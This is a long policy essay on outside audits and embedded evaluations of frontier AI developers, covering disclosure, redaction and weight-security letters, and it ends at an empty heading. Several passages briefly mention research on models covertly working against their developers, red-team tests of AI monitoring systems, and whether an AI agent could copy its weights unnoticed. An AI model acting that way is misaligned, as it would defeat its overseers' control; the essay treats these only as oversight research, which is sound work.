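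Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify the company's safety commitments and report incidents. Those commitments could include one about securing model weights. But METR's published work at Anthropic has concentrated on risks from the models themselves, and METR doesn't give a formal opinion on whether a company meets agreed criteria. METR wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

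### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Reviewer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a later test of monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
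| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. According to statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

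Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see at least one unreleased model and the raw written reasoning that models produce before they answer. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

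The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is in effect a veto over part of the work. If Transluce found the worst problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. Larkfield might similarly let an assessor inspect an unreleased model's weights and then forbid any mention of them.

Several safety researchers thought the agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment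 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that an alarm was switched off for a month. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which is still a useful warning.

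None of the four subjects is the theft of weights by outsiders, but METR's *Updates* lists two earlier projects that come closer. In March 2026 METR described how a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one of its own employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. Such tests could reveal whether an AI agent inside the company might copy weights unnoticed, but not whether a foreign intelligence service could get in. For evidence on outside attackers, customers still depend largely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates.

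### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

METR's most instructive review so far concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its 186-page August report (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), five days after the announcement of employee-like access, but had done the work under older and much weaker terms. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

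METR's best guess was that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A one-line approval that read "METR agrees that the risk was low" would have been accurate but would have left out this reason. Readers who know the reason can see that the reassurance will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

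METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt about its methods greatly reduces how much its agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader is 80% confident beforehand that the risk is low, and METR would report "low" in 95% of cases where that was true. If METR would also report "low" in 20% of cases where the risk was high, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence to 95%. If it would do so in 70% of those cases, confidence should rise only to 84%, even though the one-line approval would be the same.

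The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know this without knowing what the examples were. A security assessor could similarly write that Larkfield's alarms had performed worse in confidential incidents than its public statement implied. A thief would learn that the alarms are imperfect, but not how to avoid setting them off.

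### Redacted evidence

In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with far more access. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still give its main conclusions, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

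METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true but could mislead readers, as Larkfield would if it announced "fewer than ten" late account closures when there had been nine. An assessor who may publish only an opinion cannot correct that impression.

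In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Some researchers think private access is the wrong priority. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could verify, and that methods for measuring the risk aren't settled. If only a few reviewers can see the evidence, other scientists can't help develop the standards. The argument is strong for research on model behaviour, where outsiders may spot a flaw in an experiment, but weaker for weight security. The question of whether Larkfield closed a former employee's account has a definite answer, and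 publishing the underlying network details could help someone steal the weights.

Reviewers can sometimes protect one company's secrets by reporting on several at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the joint public report, but had no editorial control over the report. A security assessor could similarly report that two of four developers had unguarded backups without identifying them to potential thieves. Customers would want the names, so a joint report could supplement letters about each developer but not replace them.

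### Payment and the threat of losing access

Reviewers vary widely in how much they depend on the developers for money. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. METR is funded by donations and had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months by August 2026, according to its list of updates. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

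Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it is harder to judge whether Goodfire depends on OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

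Unpaid reviewers still depend on AI companies for access, and without it METR can't do this kind of work, however much money its donors give. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants.

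METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, which is somewhat reassuring. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low. A finding that Anthropic should stop using its best model would hurt the company far more, and nobody knows how it would respond.

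A fixed term and a right to explain publicly why the work ended would protect these reviewers, as they would protect a paid assessor. Transluce has a little of this protection during the work because it has the right to publish requests that are refused.

### Keeping the material safe

METR knows about unreleased models at several competing companies, so someone who stole its information could learn a great deal. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and what its model can do, and they refer to the model by a codename. This limits what one careless or dishonest employee could reveal.

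In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security. Its SOC 2 report predates both incidents and covers only the design of its controls, so developers couldn't have learned about either from it.

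Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaking evidence by leaving it on the developer's systems. Anthropic supplies METR's team with company hardware and a workspace, and OpenAI has its assessors work on site. An attacker who broke into METR's own network would then find less. The developer can also track which files reviewers open, as Homewood and colleagues recommend, and could notice if a reviewer began copying unrelated documents.

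But the same arrangement could let the developer watch the reviewer. If Larkfield's assessor kept its notes on a Larkfield laptop, managers might see which weakness it had found and change the records before it asked for them. They could also work out which employee had spoken to it. The assessor should keep its interview notes and draft conclusions on a machine that Larkfield can't read, even if that machine never leaves the building, and take away only a hash of the notes.

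## Laws and agreements that call for audits of frontier developers

Outside reviewers have so far needed a developer's permission to inspect it. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The law is far more detailed than the promise, but neither sets a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

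### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, applies its audit clause to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would pass the computing threshold in about 29 days.

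The revenue test excludes a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, even though a thief might want its model weights just as much.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If Larkfield hired its auditor in December 2028, the first report might not appear until well into 2029. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can later use the list to see which companies should have published an audit.

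### The auditor's qualifications and access

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Safety experts may not know how to protect a data centre from spies, so Larkfield's customers would still have to check whether the auditor had security specialists. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, and the Act doesn't name a security standard or specify a level of assurance.

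Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, and unlike California's AB 1405, it doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design. It does require the auditor to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

Larkfield must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing documents. These precautions make theft through the auditor less likely, but a strict ban on notes could leave the auditor with almost no working papers. A later inspector would then find it hard to tell whether the auditor had tested 40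 closed accounts or four. Larkfield could avoid this by letting the auditor keep a full file in a locked room on site.

The Act has no procedure for settling disputes about what is reasonably necessary. An auditor who couldn't see the export logs could describe the gap in the report, which must explain the auditor's method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

### What the report must contain

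| Required content | What a reader might learn about Larkfield's weights |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether it kept its published promises about them |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations | That staff exported weights without a second approval |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls | Whether the senior managers in charge have enough authority |
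| The auditor's staff and any conflicts of interest | Whether one of them used to advise Larkfield |
| Method, and the nature of the information reviewed | Whether the auditor tested logs or only read policies |
| The lead auditor's signature | Who is answerable for the result |

This is much more than a SOC 3 report would reveal, but the auditor could still omit Larkfield's two forgotten accounts because only material deviations have to appear.

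Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish it on its website with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary of the findings.

### Who decides what to redact

Larkfield, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

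A description such as "We removed two paragraphs about a weakness at a supplier, which we have not yet repaired" would warn customers without naming the supplier. But it isn't clear that the Act rules out a description as vague as "Removed for cybersecurity reasons", which would tell them hardly anything. Trade secrets are also a broad ground for redaction, since a company could argue that the whole design of its defences is one.

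The auditor has no control over the redactions and no express right to comment on them. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its findings, and an auditor in Illinois would have to negotiate a similar right. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkfield's summary reported full compliance while the hidden pages described serious failures, the state's Attorney General could sue, but would first have to find out what was on those pages.

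### What state officials receive

Larkfield must send the agency and the Attorney General the same redacted report that anyone can download. Either office can then ask for access to the auditor's report, but the Act grants this access "with redactions" too.

In another clause, however, the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" either office from the state's freedom of information law, along with any of the auditor's working papers they hold. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to hold full reports at least sometimes. The audit clause doesn't require a developer to hand over a full report, but Larkfield might volunteer it, or the Attorney General might obtain it as evidence in a lawsuit.

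Officials could also argue that redactions have to be "necessary", and that showing a network plan to two people in a secure office doesn't endanger security the way publishing it would. This reading is sensible, but a court might reject it. Until the question is settled, the auditor could be the only outsider who has read the full report.

### Published audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

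The European Union has more experience with requiring audits and letting companies redact the reports. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits cover duties such as handling complaints about illegal content, not the security of AI models. The first large group of reports came out in late 2024.

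A platform may remove confidential information and details that would make its service vulnerable from the public version of the report. It must then send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Officials can therefore check whether the platform has hidden something embarrassing, a check the Illinois Act doesn't guarantee.

The public versions remained fairly informative because auditors had to give a separate conclusion on each duty. The overall opinion was less useful, because under the EU's audit rules a platform with one small failure gets the same negative opinion as a platform with many. Several platforms received negative conclusions from auditors they had chosen and paid, which suggests that a detailed, compulsory format makes bad news harder to hide.

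The reports also had weaknesses that could recur in Illinois. Many of the legal duties use vague words such as "timely", and auditors relied partly on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which covered some of the most disputed subjects.

### What the Illinois audit tests about weights

Larkfield must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It must follow the framework, and the auditor checks whether it did. The Act doesn't require the defences to reach any of RAND's five security levels or to withstand any particular attacker.

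Suppose Larkfield promises two approvals for every export of weights, while a competitor promises "appropriate access controls". If Larkfield skips the second approval in 20 of its 2,000 exports, the auditor may have to report a material deviation. The competitor could let a single engineer approve every export and still comply. A developer that breaks its own framework also faces a civil penalty under the Act, so cautious lawyers have the same reason to keep frameworks vague as the SolarWinds ruling gave them.

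Some parts of the Act discourage this. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If Larkfield materially changed its rules, it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so customers could see that it had dropped the second approval. The penalties are small, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and losing customers after a bad report would probably cost more.

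The Act doesn't define "unreleased", so the word's meaning could be disputed. It most naturally describes weights that nobody outside the company can download, including those of a model that Larkfield sells access to online. But a developer could argue that a model is "released" once customers can use it. On that reading, this part of the framework wouldn't cover the weights of Larkfield's most popular product from the day it launched.

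Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Illinois within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkfield's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkfield might not have to report it. The audit report could then be the first public sign of a problem.

### Replacing the auditor

The Act has no clause on replacing an auditor. Larkfield could hire a different firm every year without giving a reason, and the former auditor has no right to publish its side of a dispute.

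Dismissal during the audit is more worrying. The 30-day deadline starts when the developer receives the report, so if Larkfield dismissed its auditor in October, before the report was finished, it would have nothing to publish. It would still need an audit from another auditor, but readers of the second auditor's report might never learn about the first auditor. An auditor must describe its own method and conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't require it to mention a predecessor.

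An employee who knew what had happened would have some protection. Developers may not retaliate when staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report violations of the Act to officials. The Act also adds such disclosures to the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers other employees. But replacing an auditor isn't itself a violation, so an employee might have nothing to report unless the company had also misled the public.

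### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper finds the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), that audit has "no analog" in the other two laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

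California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows redactions on the same grounds as the Illinois law. Developers must likewise describe and justify them and keep the redacted text for five years. New York also lets companies protect sensitive details in what they publish. Readers in California and New York have to trust the developer's reason for redacting a passage about weight security, whereas in Illinois an outside auditor will at least have read the passage and compared it with what the company does.

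Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Illinois and California require a developer's framework to cover much the same subjects, so an Illinois audit can make the developer's promises about model weights more believable without making them stronger.

### The prospect of a federal law

A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal AI bill also contained provisions on verification, which bind no one unless Congress enacts them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that at the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

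The Illinois Act lets the state agency designate future federal rules that a developer may follow instead, if they include independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the Act's. The clause describes these as audits of how a company assesses catastrophic risks and reports critical incidents. It doesn't mention weight security, so a developer might be able to replace the Illinois audit with a federal one that never examined who could copy its weights. Congress could also override state AI laws altogether, as some members have already tried to do.

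### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House listed xAI as SpaceX in December. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

The accord calls for four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The controls should monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems. The list doesn't include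 protecting model weights from theft, though a company could add it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also announce a timetable for technical controls by that day and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January deadline.

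The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to test against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Voluntary, "morally binding" in Trump's words |
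| First auditor hired | From 1 January 2028 | By 31 December 2026 |
| Audit finished | No date | No date |
| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence, with access to experts in frontier safety | Undefined |
| Independence | No financial interests, no fee that depends on the result | Required but undefined |
| Scope | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework, including weight security | Whether the company's controls on its models work |
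| Publication | Redacted report and summary within 30 days of receipt | No stated duty, though the board committee receives the reports |

OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that they have already kept the promise, because the accord accepts an "evaluator" and both companies have let reviewers in. The wording agreed in December mentions only an auditor but doesn't define the word.

### The dispute over flexibility

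Critics object that the companies can largely design their own supervision. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that they remain free to define its scope and scale. Desai warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Another professional auditor, writing for Federal News Network, adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both writers might gain business from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment showed that lenient auditors do win clients this way.

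The companies have a reasonable case for starting with loose standards. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A detailed checklist written in 2026 might have auditors looking for outdated problems in 2028. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that legislators might later put into law. The accord could also put auditors inside companies a year before Illinois requires any, which would give everyone some experience of what works. Desai shares one of the companies' concerns, that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers.

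These arguments don't apply to disclosing what else a company buys from its auditor, setting a completion date or publishing the scope of the audit, since none of these depends on how AI develops. Some checks on model weights will also stay the same. For example, an auditor in 2028 will still need to know where every copy is, even if attackers have much better tools by then.

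## What a public letter on model-weight security would have to say

Illinois will make the largest developers publish a summary of each audit, but the law doesn't specify what it must say about model weights. The summary should give customers enough detail to judge the audit while helping a thief as little as possible. American nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for 20 years. They publish a short letter about each security inspection and withhold the report.

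### What nuclear inspectors publish

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to keep the results of many security reviews secret. In April 2006, it announced that letters would reveal whether inspectors had found problems (NRC, 2006). The letters would also confirm that the plant had fixed any problems or compensated for them, for instance by posting extra armed guards, but would not describe the problems.

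NRC's *IMC 0612 Exhibit 4* (2012) provides letter templates that disclose much less about security findings than about reactor safety findings. In a safety letter, inspectors describe a serious finding and rate it white, yellow or red, in rising order of danger. In a security letter, they write only that there were "one or more findings" worse than green, the mildest rating, so readers can't tell how many there were or how serious they were.

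Members of the public had complained that they learned about security at their local plant from the news or from rumour. *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008) recommended publishing each finding's colour and general subject, such as access control. The 2012 template still left out both for serious findings.

The NRC is more open about totals. According to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* (2026), 156 security inspections at power plants in 2025 led to 59 minor findings and two escalated enforcement actions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) disclosed that two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022 had found hundreds of deficiencies.

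The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a campaign group, wanted yearly figures as well, because a three-year total of ten findings doesn't show whether the yearly count fell from six to one or rose from one to six. It argued that an enemy couldn't use such figures, since plants had already fixed the problems and the totals didn't reveal which plant had which. Totals for a handful of frontier developers would come closer to revealing which developer had the problems. But Larkfield could safely publish its own yearly count of repaired failures.

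### A specimen letter

The letter below is an illustration. Both Larkfield and its assessor, Brackwell Assurance, are invented.

> Criteria: Larkfield Weight Security Criteria, version 2.1.
>
> Attackers considered: Criminal groups, and employees acting alone. We did not assess defences against foreign intelligence services.
>
> Places: Every copy we could identify of weights that the public cannot download. Larkfield keeps these at two data centres, one cloud provider and one backup site.
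>
> Period: 1 January to 30 June 2026.
>
> Access refused: Larkfield did not let us interview two security engineers. We obtained the evidence we needed from system records.
>
> Work: We checked all 2,000 logged exports for two approvals, compared the log with network records, and tested the accounts of 40 former employees.
>
> Assurance: Reasonable.
>
> Main judgements: Two accounts stayed open for nine days. We consider this immaterial because nobody used them and neither could export weights without a second approval.
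>
> Exclusions: The cloud provider's own staff and buildings, and tampering with hardware before delivery.
>
> Other business: Larkfield paid us $40,000 for staff training in 2025. This audit supplies 12% of our income.
>
> Opinion: In our opinion, Larkfield's controls met the criteria in all material respects throughout the period.
>
> Brackwell Assurance, 28 October 2026

| Line | What a reader gains | What an attacker could learn |
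|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The rules, and a way to notice if next year's version is weaker | Which obstacles exist, but no way round them |
| Attackers considered | A warning not to count on protection from spies | That this assessor didn't test the defences against spies |
| Places | A list to check against Larkfield's other statements | That a cloud copy and a backup exist, but not where |
| Period | The age of the evidence | Almost nothing |
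| Access refused | A question to put to Larkfield | That two engineers may know something sensitive, but not their names |
| Work | Whether the assessor tested every export or only a few | Which records an insider would have to falsify |
| Assurance | How much confidence the assessor claims | Nothing |
| Main judgements | How strict the assessor was | That Larkfield has sometimes closed accounts late |
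| Exclusions | Which risks need a separate report | Where this assessor didn't look |
| Other business | The assessor's reasons to please Larkfield | A pretext for a fake email from Brackwell |
| Opinion | Whether Larkfield passed | Little if it is clean, but an adverse one may attract attacks |

The lines on attackers and exclusions reveal the most. But a foreign intelligence service would probably test Larkfield's defenses anyway, and without these lines a customer might wrongly assume that the opinion covered spies. The line about late account closures is safe to publish only if Larkfield has fixed the process. Otherwise, a thief might start watching for departing engineers.

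Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Brackwell had found no substitute for the two interviews, it would have had to qualify its opinion or disclaim one. They also note that other fields often treat getting 10% or 15% of fees from one client as a threat to a firm's independence, though the limit may have to be higher in a market with so few developers. Brackwell gets 12% of its fees from this client, which is within the disputed range, and readers can judge whether that threatens its independence.

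### A serious weakness that Larkfield hasn't repaired

Suppose that in July Brackwell discovers that any of 300 engineers can copy weights from the cloud provider without a second approval, and could have done so throughout the audit period. Larkfield needs 90 days to replace the faulty software. A clean opinion would be false. Thieves would learn from an adverse opinion, even one without details, that there is a weakness to find. If Brackwell publishes nothing, customers will keep relying on last year's clean letter.

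Larkfield should first look for temporary protection. It could disconnect the cloud copy for three months, though this would set its research back somewhat. Brackwell could then check that the route was closed and publish the adverse opinion with much less danger.

NRC staff proposed a similar order of events in 2008. Under Borchardt's criteria, officials would release a finding only if it didn't reveal a vulnerability, couldn't help anyone plan an attack, and concerned a problem the plant had corrected or compensated for. The last condition is reasonable for nuclear plants because the NRC makes sure they compensate for problems. If nobody can force Larkfield to act, the same condition would reward delay, since Larkfield could keep the opinion secret for as long as it left the weakness open.

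Sometimes no temporary protection is good enough. Suppose the daily chance of theft is 0.05% while the weakness is secret and 0.2% after an adverse opinion is published. Over a 90-day repair, the chance of theft is about 4% if the weakness stays secret and 16% if it doesn't. If publication led Larkfield to finish in 20 days, the chance would be about 4%. Immediate publication would therefore reduce the risk of theft only if it made the repair more than four times as fast. Nobody knows the real rates. Larkfield's customers can't protect the weights themselves, however, so an early warning helps them less than it helps users of flawed software.

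| | Publish at once | Fixed repair period, with confidential notice to an authority | Dated letter after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers learn during the repair | That Larkfield failed | Nothing | Nothing |
| What thieves learn during the repair | That a weakness exists | Nothing, unless someone leaks the notice | Nothing |
| Larkfield's reason to hurry | Lost business and fear of attack | A deadline, and an official who knows | Very little |
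| Main danger | Theft before the repair | Customers sign contracts without knowing | The repair drags on and no letter appears |

Combining the second and third choices is probably best. Brackwell would notify an authority at once, and Larkfield would have 90 days to finish the repair. Brackwell would then publish an adverse opinion whether or not the repair was finished. If it was, the letter could explain that engineers had been able to copy weights from one location without a second approval, that Larkfield had closed that route on 12 October, and that Brackwell had tested the repair. If it wasn't, the letter would report the failure without the details. The authority could allow one short extension in an emergency.

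Customers would still not know about the weakness for up to three months, and some might entrust Larkfield with secrets during that time. The contract should at least bar Larkfield from using last year's letter to win new business while it knows of the weakness. But thieves might notice if Larkfield stopped showing customers its letter.

### Why a missing letter is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why buyers can learn so much from a seller's silence. If a seller of apples in closed boxes may be vague about the number in each box but may not lie, buyers should take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should assume that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number. Milgrom (1981),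 in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not falsify them.

Suppose five developers can prove their security scores, which are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes, customers assume each has the average score, 50, so the top two have a reason to publish. The other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and customers can work out that the one that hasn't published has the worst score. Economists call this process unravelling.

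The argument depends on readers being able to tell when the developer is withholding information, as Milgrom assumes a buyer can with a seller. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller can then keep quiet about a bad result, because buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

A voluntary audit creates the same uncertainty. If 60% of developers commission one and 30% of those fail and hide the result, then 58% of all developers have no letter, but only 31% of those without a letter failed an audit. If every developer had to be audited and only those that failed stayed silent, a missing letter would always mean failure. A public register of audits would have much the same effect. Grossman also assumes that disclosure does almost no harm to whoever discloses, but a well-defended developer might keep quiet to avoid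 helping thieves.

Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, but many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A busy customer may make the same mistake with Larkfield. A foreign intelligence service that follows every developer's letters probably won't, so silence could mislead the customer and still alert the attacker.

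A fixed publication date would solve much of this problem, for example if every assessor published its letter exactly 120 days after the audit period ended, whatever the result. Brackwell's letter for January to June would come out on 28 October, like the specimen, and nobody could infer anything from its absence in August. Larkfield would have its full 90 days to repair any weakness that Brackwell found by 30 July. The drawback is that customers of well-defended developers would also have to wait.

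### How a letter goes stale

The specimen letter's newest evidence is four months old on the day the letter is published. If Brackwell audits every half-year on the same schedule, that evidence will be ten months old when the next letter replaces it on 30 April. By then Larkfield may have hired hundreds of people and moved its weights.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors could examine governance and general security once or twice a year, do an extra review after a major event such as a new model release, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation must seek an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Nobody has yet agreed how big a change at an AI company should trigger a new review.

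A short list of triggers, such as a new storage site or a change in who can approve exports, would cover many of the changes that matter for model weights. Larkfield would have to report these changes to Brackwell, which would mark the letter "under review" on its website. An attacker would learn that something had changed, but if routine moves also triggered the label, the attacker couldn't tell from it whether there was a new weakness.

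### Later discoveries and withdrawal

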